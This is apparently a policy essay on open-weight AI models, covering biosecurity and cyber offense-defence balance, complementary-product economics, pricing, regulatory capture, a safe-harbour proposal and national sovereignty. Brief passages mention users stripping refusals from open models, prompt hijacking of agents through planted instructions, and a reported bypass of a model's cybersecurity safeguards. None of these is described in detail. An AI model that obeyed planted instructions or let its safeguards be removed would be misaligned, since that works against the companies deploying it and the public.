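Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. US regulators authorised it that December, and vaccinating most of the population took many more months. Nearly all of that time went into trials, manufacturing and distribution, so a model that could design the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

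Each of the conditions that can favour defenders in software is harder to meet in biology. A programmer might find and fix most of the flaws in a browser, but a vaccine laboratory can't identify every possible dangerous virus and vaccinate people against it in advance. Even when a vaccine exists, someone still has to manufacture it and inject it into each person. More skill on both sides may not help defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good one might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

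The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but says many questions remain open. Much of the defence against a pandemic doesn't depend on designing a cure. Governments can stockpile masks, monitor sewage for new viruses, improve ventilation and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Some of these measures would work against a virus nobody had seen before. But they depend more on money and preparation than on every laboratory having a frontier model, so they do little to support the case for open release.

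A better objection to Amodei is that an attacker with perfect instructions could still fail to make a virus if a model can't teach the necessary laboratory skills. Unlike software, which runs anywhere, a virus has to be made by hand in a laboratory. Growing cells and assembling genetic material take practice, and things go wrong for reasons that written instructions don't cover.

### The randomised trial with novices

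*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a beginner can carry out a procedure, or even knows what to ask. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks represented the process of making a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which participants had used models, and independent judges assessed the results.

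The main measure was the share of people who completed the whole process, which was 5.2% with models and 6.6% with only the internet. That difference was far from statistically significant. People with models did better on four out of five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

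The researchers then pooled the tasks and estimated that having a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical one by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 could have cut that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The evidence on the full process is even weaker, because only nine of the 153 people finished it and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

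This trial is fairly good evidence that models available in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over one summer, but it does not prove that models don't help people make biological weapons. The finding is still useful because some people had expected a much larger effect based on models' scores on written tests.

The trial can't show how much later models would help. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from photographs and plan the next day's work might help more than one that mainly answers questions. Users also get better at asking models for help. The trial also didn't cover people with some laboratory training, who may have less to learn about technique and more to gain from specialist knowledge. If open models trail closed ones in biology by months, as they do in other fields, today's strongest open models are already more capable than the models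 Hong and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

The trial also didn't test the second half of Amodei's argument, because it measured how hard it is to make a virus and not how long a country would take to respond to one. Testing a model before release has the same limitation. Amodei wants to use such testing to answer questions about attackers and defenders, but it can't measure how fast a country's factories could produce a vaccine.

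### How quickly defenders can act

The speed of defence also varies within software. A browser company can test a fix and automatically update most of its users within days. A small hospital may run scanners that staff can't update without the manufacturer's approval. Both face attackers with the same models. An open model could help the browser company find flaws before anyone exploits them, but it could also make the hospital less safe by helping attackers study published fixes to find flaws its scanners still have.

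Such delays already account for much of the damage. Anthropic wrote in June that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are publicly known but patched on only some devices. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months of Mythos Preview's announcement. GLM-5.3-Flash's $20.40 attack used flaws of this kind. Cheaper searching for flaws doesn't help an organisation that already knows about a flaw but hasn't managed to install the fix.

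*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding whether cyber conflict favours attackers overall is probably not very useful, since the goal is to shift the balance towards defence either way. For a release decision, this means looking at what defenders would do with extra time. Anthropic gave selected defenders more than four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks. Two weeks may be enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but it is very little time for a hospital or power company to update its equipment.

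Open release is therefore easiest to defend where people can use the model to find flaws and can repair them quickly. This is often true in software, where denying defenders good models would be harmful. In biology, a head start of several months would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus. The extra time could help only if governments used it to build defences that work before anyone has identified the threat. The few laboratories and agencies doing this work could get supervised access to a model without its weights being public, though smaller laboratories in poorer countries might be left out.

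## Why companies give away models that complement their products

Many of the companies that call for wide access to open-weight models earn money when people use them. Nvidia sells the processors, Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres, and Meta sells advertising in services that use AI. Anthropic, which wants more control, sells access to closed models. Each side accuses the other of arguing for its own profits. The economics of complementary products helps to estimate how much each has at stake.

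### Complements and commodities

Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In *Strategy Letter V*, Spolsky (2002) used this to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. A company wants the complements of its product to be as cheap as possible. A complement is cheapest when it is a commodity, meaning that many rivals sell versions buyers can't tell apart.

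Microsoft, for example, refused to give IBM an exclusive licence for the operating system of its personal computer. It sold the same system to hundreds of companies that had copied IBM's machine, and their competition drove down the price of computers, all of which needed an operating system. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell more server software. Spolsky also argues that Sun Microsystems got this wrong. It sold hardware but promoted Java, which let programs run on any manufacturer's machine, so customers had less reason to choose Sun's.

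Gwern's *Laws of Tech* applies the idea to products made of many layers. A phone needs chips, a radio, an operating system and apps, and it isn't obvious which maker will keep most of the profit. A company that dominates one layer does best if the others are crowded with competitors. Gwern observes that Meta, Google and Nvidia, which earn their money from advertising or hardware, release many AI models and datasets, while companies that sell access to models release less. OpenAI mostly stopped publishing language models once it began selling access to GPT-3. It still released Whisper, which turns speech into text that customers can send to OpenAI's paid models.

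### What a free model is worth to a seller of computing

Suppose users need one unit of a model and one unit of computing, and supplying either costs nothing. If the model's price is m and the price of computing is c, users buy

100 − 50(m + c)

units of each. One company controls the model and another controls computing. The computing company earns c × (100 − 50m − 50c), which is highest when c = 1 − m/2. By the same reasoning, the model company does best when m = 1 − c/2. Both conditions hold when each company charges 2/3. Users then pay 1.33 for the pair and buy 33.3 units, and each company earns 22.2. The combined price is higher than either company would want if it owned both products, because each ignores the sales that its own price costs the other.

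If someone then publishes an equally good model for free, the computing company raises its price to 1, sells 50 units and earns 50. Users pay 1 in total instead of 1.33, even though computing has become more expensive.

The computing company earns 27.8 more per period when the model is free, so it would pay up to that much each period to fund it. It could instead buy the model company and set both prices itself. It would also earn 50 that way, but the model company's owners would want at least 22.2 per period for giving up their profits. Funding a free model is therefore the better choice if it costs less than 22.2 per period.

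If many companies sell identical computing, competition pushes its price down to its cost, which is zero here. The table compares the four cases. The users' gain is how much they value what they buy, minus what they pay.

| Market | Users pay | Units sold | Model company earns | Computing companies earn | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists | 1.33 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
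| Free model, one computing company | 1.00 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| One model company, competitive computing | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Free model, competitive computing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Users gain most when both products are competitive, but then no computing company earns anything from the extra demand, so someone else has to fund the model. Even if a few companies keep the price of computing at 1, a company with a fifth of the market gets only a fifth of the 27.8, or about 5.6, and its rivals benefit from any free model it funds.

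### Chip makers and cloud hosts

Nvidia is the closest real match to the computing company in the example. In ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, Bryan Catanzaro, its vice-president for applied deep learning research, says the programme isn't charity and gives two reasons for publishing models. Nvidia learns what future chips must do by building models, and every team that builds its own AI from an open model may later buy computing.

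Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that open models had "really fueled the adoption of AI in enterprises", CIO Dive reported. According to Gerut (2026), he argued in February 2026 that computing and revenue are essentially the same thing in an AI economy, because companies can't sell a model's output without the computing capacity to produce it.

Nvidia would still have customers if open models disappeared, because closed labs also buy its chips and it has announced an investment in Anthropic. But it would have fewer kinds of customer. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, whereas Tom's Hardware points out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) that many companies running open models on their own machines or on regional clouds do not. Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Nvidia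 has a financial interest in not depending on a few powerful customers who could replace its chips. The Daily Upside adds that free models take revenue that closed labs could otherwise spend on developing chips.

It's hard to tell how much Nvidia spends on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports a plan to invest $26 billion in them over five years, based on a securities filing and interviews with executives. The filing lists that sum as commitments to rent cloud computing, for research and for Nvidia's own cloud service, so the amount for open models may be smaller. Even the full sum would average $5.2 billion a year, about 1.4% of Nvidia's annualized revenue, based on the $96.2 billion it reported for the quarter to July 2026. Open models would only have to increase demand for chips slightly to pay for themselves.

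Nvidia faces a version of Sun's problem, because people can adapt an open model to run on a competitor's chips. Designing models and chips together gives it some protection. ByteByteGo explains that Nvidia trained its larger Nemotron models in a number format with four bits per value because its next processors would handle that format quickly. Others can still convert the weights for different hardware. Microsoft lists Nvidia's rival AMD among the signatories to the July letter.

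Cloud companies have a similar interest but a weaker position. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) notes that open models increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services. But when a dozen companies host the same model, customers can move to the cheapest one. According to State of AI, Amazon hosts other companies' models, designs chips, publishes Ergo and is Anthropic's largest investor. It signed the letter, but it stands to make money whether people choose open or closed models.

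If open weights increase competition among sellers of chips and cloud services, as the signatories claim, some signatories will earn less from open models than their critics assume. The computing company in the example gains only because it has few competitors. Nvidia can likewise benefit from cheap models as long as its chips remain hard to replace, but users would do better if both models and chips became cheap.

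### Meta's changes of policy

Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with the model Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them doesn't undercut its revenue the way it would a closed lab's. His other main concern was that another company could restrict what Meta did with AI, as Apple's rules had limited what Meta's apps could offer on Apple's phones. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* reports his view that Llama could become the industry standard only if Meta kept its models open "generation after generation".

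Meta's case differs somewhat from Nvidia's, because people who download Llama don't have to buy anything from Meta. Meta mainly benefits when outsiders improve tools that it also uses and when no rival controls the technology its services need. In *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert argues that Nvidia wants many organisations to build and run their own models, while Meta can flood the market with good free ones.

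Meta protected its commercial position even when it gave models away. The Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission to use the model, which kept it from Meta's largest rivals. The Open Source Initiative objected that a model with such limits wasn't open source.

Zuckerberg's position had changed by July 2025, a year after the essay. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta had recently spent heavily to recruit researchers for a new laboratory, and Llama 4 had disappointed. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Even after releasing Muse Glimmer that August, it kept its strongest model closed.

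Outsiders can't tell how much of this change was about safety and how much about money, since both favored the same decision. Rising training costs could explain it even if beliefs about risk stayed the same. If a free model earns its sponsor 27.8 and costs 10 to build, publishing it makes sense. If the next one earns the same but costs 40, publishing it doesn't make sense unless the sponsor also sells access. In *What comes next with open models*, Lambert argues that very few companies have a real financial reason to build open models, and that Meta's reason for Llama is hard to sustain.

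The incentive can reverse again. Lambert wrote in August 2026 that publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would severely slow revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg might find that attractive if Meta kept earning little from selling access to its own models.

### Developers whose product is the model

The complement argument fits some Chinese developers well. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can profit when people build on its Qwen models. But Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to the same models they give away, which seems to go against Spolsky's rule.

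GZERO Media suggests that Chinese companies have other motives. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, and an open release lets developers around the world help improve a model and make it run efficiently. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told the outlet that this help is particularly useful to a company trying to catch up with an established one. Wide use also gives Beijing influence abroad. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, offered different reasons in 2024, saying that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead and that openness earns respect, helps attract talented people, and is more a matter of culture than of business.

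This strategy can fail badly. Gwern describes how Stability AI paid for the development of the Stable Diffusion image generators and published their weights. People used the models widely, but few paid for Stability's own hosting or customisation. The gains went to specialised competitors, cheap cloud hosts and hobbyists.

Moonshot has some protection against this, because it has exclusive use of its new models until it publishes the weights. After that, its licence conditions give it a way to charge larger hosts, which Stability's early licences did not.

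### What closed labs gain from restrictions

The same example can help test the motives of closed labs. Suppose there is a free model that every user values at 0.3 less than the closed one. The closed lab can't charge more than 0.3 without losing its customers. The computing company earns the most by charging 0.85. Users then buy 42.5 units at a combined price of 1.15, so the lab earns 12.8 and the computing company earns 36.1.

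A ban on the free model would restore the two monopolies. The lab would gain about 9.5 per period and the computing company would lose about 13.9, while users would pay 1.33. If the free model improved until users valued it only 0.1 less than the lab's model, the lab would earn 4.8 and a ban would raise its profit by 17.5. Whether or not open models are dangerous, closed labs therefore have a stronger interest in restrictions as those models catch up, and computing companies have an interest in opposing restrictions.

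Anthropic has a large business to protect. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, that it was preparing to go public, and that business customers were still paying premium prices. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has "never been my goal". His opposition to a ban is some evidence for that, but he also supports measures that could help his company, such as limits on distillation, which would make it harder for rivals to imitate Claude. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that all three of his proposals favour companies that already own the computing power.

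The effect of mandatory testing on Anthropic is less clear, because its own models would have to pass too. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks predicts long queues for approval, which would delay Claude as well as competing models. But a lab that already tests its models might find the requirement easier to meet.

Google and OpenAI don't fit a simple division by business model, because both sell closed models yet signed the letter. Google also sells cloud computing and its own chips. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with developers and the White House, and signing didn't oblige it to publish its best model. Such motives are easy to suggest after a company has acted, which is a good reason not to rely on them too much.

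### What a motive can and cannot prove

A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims, especially when it chose the tests or holds the only data, but it does not show that the claims are false. Nvidia's interest in selling chips and Anthropic's interest in selling Claude are not evidence of whether a model such as GLM-5.3 is safe or can help someone make a virus.

A company can release a model out of self-interest without harming the public. In the example, replacing the model monopoly with a free model raises the users' gain from 11.1 to 25. Including both companies' profits, the total benefit rises from 55.6 to 75, before the cost of building the model. But the calculation leaves out people who never buy anything, such as the victims of a cyberattack. If the free model caused them more than 19.4 of extra harm in each period, society would be worse off, yet the computing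 company would still earn 50. Someone other than the companies has to measure that harm, because it affects neither the profit from releasing a model nor the profit from banning it.

A company's motive is a better guide to whether it will keep releasing free models. Gwern gives the example of Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. In 2000 it opened the game's core rules to other publishers to sell more of its own rulebooks. After the game became far more popular, the company tried to impose a stricter licence in 2022, and backed down only when other publishers rebelled. An AI company that has published one model's weights can likewise keep its next model closed. If cheap competition has left no other company earning enough to train a replacement, users will have to keep using an ageing model or start paying for a closed one.

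## Effects on competition, prices and concentration of power

Only the developer of a closed model, or a few companies it has licensed, can sell access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough servers can sell access to the same model, so the sellers have to compete on price, speed and service.

### How competing hosts lower the price

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes the low price of Chinese models largely to competition between the companies that host them, including cloud giants such as Amazon and specialist firms such as Together AI. Suppose one host spends $1 on computing to process a million tokens and charges $3. A second can offer the same weights for $2.50 and still make a profit, a third can charge $2, and so on until the price is only a little above $1.

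Undercutting a rival works only if customers switch. A customer that uses a billion tokens a month saves $500 a month by switching from the first host to the second. Because both run the same model, the switch might take an engineer one day and cost perhaps $800, which the savings would cover in under two months. Switching from one closed model to another requires rewriting instructions and testing the results again. If that costs $20,000, the same savings would take 40 months to cover it. A closed developer can therefore charge somewhat more than its rivals before customers leave.

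Even when many hosts offer a model, the price of using it can stay above the cost of computing. Moonshot's licence gives it a way to charge large hosts, which may pass the fee on, and some hosts can charge more because they run a model faster or more reliably. Even when hosts compete with each other, they still have to pay the prices chip makers set.

### Prices in 2026

Open models cost less than closed ones in comparisons from 2026, but the size of the gap varies. The newsletter Zero In and the investor Tunguz compared prices per token, while Blaze Media compared the cost of completing a task. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* and NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* give rougher ratios.

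| Source | Open model | Closed model | Open price as a share of closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | Median leading open-weight model | GPT-5.2 | About 85% |
| NDTV | Best open models | Best closed models, per unit of capability | About 33% |
| Zero In | Kimi K3 | Claude | 30% |
| R Street Institute | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models | About 20% |
| Blaze Media | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Under 5% |
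| Blaze Media | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 2.5% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by July, and DeepSeek's models are unusually cheap even among open ones. Prices per token can also mislead, because a model that costs half as much per token but writes twice as many tokens costs the same to use. Blaze Media's figures account for this, but they come from particular benchmarks and may not hold for other work.

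These prices are for hosted use. Someone who runs a downloaded model pays nothing per token but has to rent or buy machines, which cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Even a compressed copy of K3 needs about eighteen H100 processors, which cost about $1,300 a day at an assumed $3 an hour each. K3's list price is $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, or $4.20 per million for a customer whose traffic is nine-tenths input. That customer would need to process more than 300 million tokens a day for its own machines to be cheaper, not counting staff. Compared with Claude, which costs $14 per million on the same mix, the break-even point is about 93 million tokens a day. A model small enough for one processor would cost $72 a day to run, so self-hosting a small model saves money at much lower volumes.

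*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the money. If that is right, closed models bring in about twelve times as much per unit of work. Lower prices for open models explain some of this gap, but customers may also use closed models for harder jobs, and people who run an open model themselves pay no provider.

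NDTV reports that enterprise use of open models has fallen because large companies pay more for closed models to get support, managed services and the best performance, though many send routine work to cheaper open models. Companies that stay with a closed model may still benefit from open ones. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* summarises an argument from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that a dominant seller has to keep its prices down if customers could easily leave. On this view, open models hold prices down as generic drugs do, and this effect will weaken if developers stop publishing them. Alibaba already offers more of its models only through a paid service, though Amazon and Meta have recently moved the other way.

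A ban on the cheapest open models would immediately raise some customers' costs. In July, the startups opposing a ban on foreign models called it a "tax on intelligence", the Atlantic Council reports. At the prices above, if a startup using a billion tokens a month had to replace K3 with Claude, its monthly bill would rise from $4,200 to $14,000, although it would get a stronger model.

Low prices could also discourage investment in better models. Dean Ball argues that open weights threaten the spending needed to reach the frontier. Stout replies that Ball cannot also claim that the frontier is still steep and valuable, and that customers who switch are deciding that the best model isn't worth its price. But both of Ball's claims can be true if frontier models stay ahead of open ones only briefly. If a frontier model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $600 million a month until a free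 equivalent appears, a seven-month lead brings in $4.2 billion. A four-month lead brings in only $2.4 billion, so the lab loses $600 million even though its model was clearly the best in the world.

### Control over access and control over development

Supporters of open weights also fear that a few companies, or one government, could decide who gets to use AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that control by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The Cato Institute sees open models as protection against a government that interferes with access to information or services.

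Downloaded weights can protect users from losing access to a model, as happened with the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They offer less protection for the largest models, because most users can't run these themselves and depend on outside hosts. A government could order the hosts within its borders to stop offering them.

Access to a model also does not by itself give users a say in how companies develop AI. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on open-sourcing highly capable models, argued elsewhere that year against equating wider access with democratisation, which can also mean sharing AI's profits or its governance. A hospital that downloads K3 controls its own copy but has no influence over what Moonshot trains next.

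Training the next model still takes scarce chips and a lot of money. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that this bottleneck is concentrated and likely to remain so, citing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Venzke (2024), in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach*, warned that open weights might create lively competition among applications but that concentration elsewhere might cancel it out. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* predicts a two-tier arrangement in which AI is used throughout society but a few companies own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure.

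This objection is right about development, but it understates what users gain. A dominant chip maker can raise its prices or refuse to sell, which limits who can train new models and how many people can run existing ones. But it normally can't see what customers run on chips they have already bought, and it can't ban them for a prompt it dislikes, as the developer of a closed model can. Open weights therefore spread control over the everyday use of models much more than control over the development of new ones, and users keep control over use only for models that somebody has chosen to publish.

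### Regulatory capture and the cost of testing

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn regulation to their own advantage at the public's expense. Axios reports that David Sacks and other critics see this danger in the closed labs' warnings about open models. They argue that rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

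Safety rules can protect labs from competition even if the labs' safety concerns are sincere. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks many of their safety views are "very genuinely held", but he also describes the labs as vulnerable to cheaper rivals, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it.

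Testing can favour large companies without anyone designing it to. Suppose it costs $10 million a year, an invented figure, whatever the developer's size.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Testing cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% |
| $5 million | 200% |

Waiting for an assessment also costs money. The partisan newsletter Amuse on X warns that if only a handful of assessors qualify and each takes months, the shortage will have the same effect as a ban. A startup that spends $2 million a month on staff and computing would spend $6 million during a three-month wait. A large lab might lose more revenue over the same period but would survive.

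Comparing testing costs with revenue exaggerates the burden on some newcomers. A developer that can raise $500 million to train a frontier model can probably raise another $10 million to test it, even before it has any sales. The cost of testing would matter much more if cheaper training methods let a small company reach the same capability for $20 million, because testing would then add 50% to the cost of training. Such a company could increase competition a lot, but its model would be no less dangerous than the more expensive one.

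The usual reply is to exempt small developers. According to Provos's *WHEN AI SAFETY BECOMES A COMPETITIVE MOAT*, Anthropic's framework would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and its developer either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. In the example above, a company covered because of its revenue would pay at most 2% of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would apply its licensing scheme only to much larger companies.

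Critics of that bill object that a regulator could later lower the thresholds. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, answers that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse. Size thresholds face the same conflict, because a company just below them could publish a dangerous model without testing it. A threshold based on capability, as in Amodei's July statement, would cover that model but could again make small developers bear the full cost.

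The government could instead run the tests and pay for them. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private market. Small developers would avoid the fee but still have to wait for the tests, and officials would gain power. Ball rejects licensing for that last reason in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, calling it "too deep a concentration of power". Sacks's charge is strongest against a rule that makes every developer hire one of a few private assessors working to standards that the big labs helped write, and much weaker against free tests with published standards, a deadline and written reasons for any refusal.

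### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

In October 2026 three scholars at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed using the labs' own request for legal protection to get more open models. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* names them as Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. The labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a provision that would shield them from liability when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The three scholars would grant it on conditions:

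1. A lab that claims the safe harbour commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
2. Each of these models goes through an independent risk evaluation, and the lab publishes the weights only if the model passes.
3. In return, the lab may work with its competitors on safety at the frontier and against theft and distillation.

Gupta and his colleagues say that American open releases are now voluntary and one-off, so developers turn to Chinese models because they can't plan around American ones. A release schedule would let a business build a product knowing that its model would have a successor. Many hosts could then offer the American models and compete on price, as they already do with Chinese ones.

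Whether labs would accept depends on how much they need antitrust protection. According to an analysis in Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact other labs about security, and the barrier may be greater for startups. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing statutes. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that antitrust officials are sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate security work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse.

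If Kanter is right, labs would be giving away valuable models for permission they mostly already have, so few would accept the bargain. Congress could make the offer more attractive by also permitting agreements on release dates or the pace of development. But such agreements can restrict competition as a cartel does, so the public would risk weaker competition in exchange for open models.

### Strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish

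The memo requires the released models to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the labs' intellectual property. It argues that some models can meet all three conditions, but concedes that the range of such models is narrow.

Only 31 points separate Kimi K3.1 Pro from the best public closed model on the general index that Raschka used. An American release would have to score within that gap to beat Kimi without matching the closed model. Amazon's Ergo scores just below the gap.

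If open models stay roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a lab that published the weights of its closed models after a year would be releasing models five to eight months behind the best free alternative. To stay ahead, it would have to publish them within about four months, while customers were still paying a premium for them. It could instead train a separate open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but it would then have to pay for a second product that competes with its first.

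Safety is the harder condition to meet for models meant for programming. A model that codes well enough to compete with GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro would probably have much of their hacking skill. Evaluators couldn't count on its refusals, because users can sometimes remove them in minutes, as Tech Policy Press points out. If evaluators set a fixed limit on hacking skill, they might fail every model strong enough to compete. They would pass most of these models if they looked only at marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, but that standard would loosen with each new Chinese release.

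American labs could also compete on qualities that don't make a model more useful to criminals. In CAISI's 2025 tests, which the memo cites, gpt-oss was at least as good as every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking, in which someone plants instructions that make a company's AI agent act against the company. Businesses that keep a model's safeguards would value that resistance, a reliable release schedule and a model small enough to run cheaply. A model could sell on these strengths without exceeding the dangerous skills of models already in circulation. It would probably win some customers from Qwen and DeepSeek, but not those who want the strongest model they can download.

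## National and institutional sovereignty

In the July letter that Nvidia published, the signatories argue that companies that build up their own models will "drive American sovereignty and prosperity". They equate a company's independence with its country's. But many American companies have gained control of their systems by downloading Chinese models, which does not make the United States more independent.

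### What countries and organisations want to control

People use the word "sovereignty" for several aims. A state may want its hospitals, ministries and companies to be able to keep using AI if a foreign supplier or government cuts them off. An organisation may want to decide where its data goes and when its systems change. A country may also want to be able to build its own models. According to Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, define sovereignty broadly enough to cover all these aims, as a desire to develop, deploy and govern AI on a nation's own terms. They also warn that many countries would rather shape their own definition than accept Washington's.

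| Aim | What downloaded weights provide | What still comes from others |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use after a cut-off | A copy that keeps running | New chips and newer models |
| Control of data and systems | A model that can run on the organisation's own machines and changes only when the organisation changes it | Knowledge of what the developer trained into it |
| Capacity to build | A base that local teams can adapt | The chips, money and expertise to train the next base |

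A downloaded model needs hardware to run, and few countries could substitute their own chips for the Nvidia processors that run the largest models. Processors that a ministry already owns keep working if Washington tightens its export rules, but it may lose access to rented ones. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The rule shows that a government can also restrict computing power that customers rent abroad. A customer who loses one host can at least run the same weights on another.

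Open weights help least with the capacity to build new models. Several governments have paid for national models that are adapted from someone else's. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People found from its configuration files that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Alibaba's Qwen. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects based wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. These teams learn to adapt a model to their language and can keep doing so with the version they have. But they have to wait for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral to release a better base model, or pay for a much larger training run.

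An article in Lawfare compares free model weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it had come to depend on. As the article argues, weights are similarly useless without the surrounding technology, but that technology doesn't have to be Chinese. Airbnb, for example, runs the Chinese model Qwen on servers in the United States. A country that accepts Chinese weights, data centres and technical support together is much closer to Ethiopia's position.

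### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of a government cutting off a closed model came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered people outside the United States, foreigners living there, and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. It made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order.

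Anthropic complied with the US government's order by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for some cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

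The controls lasted less than four weeks, and the government had removed them by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

An article in Lawfare describes three announcements as responses to the American order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. Z.ai had almost certainly trained GLM-5.2 before the order, however, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of its release.

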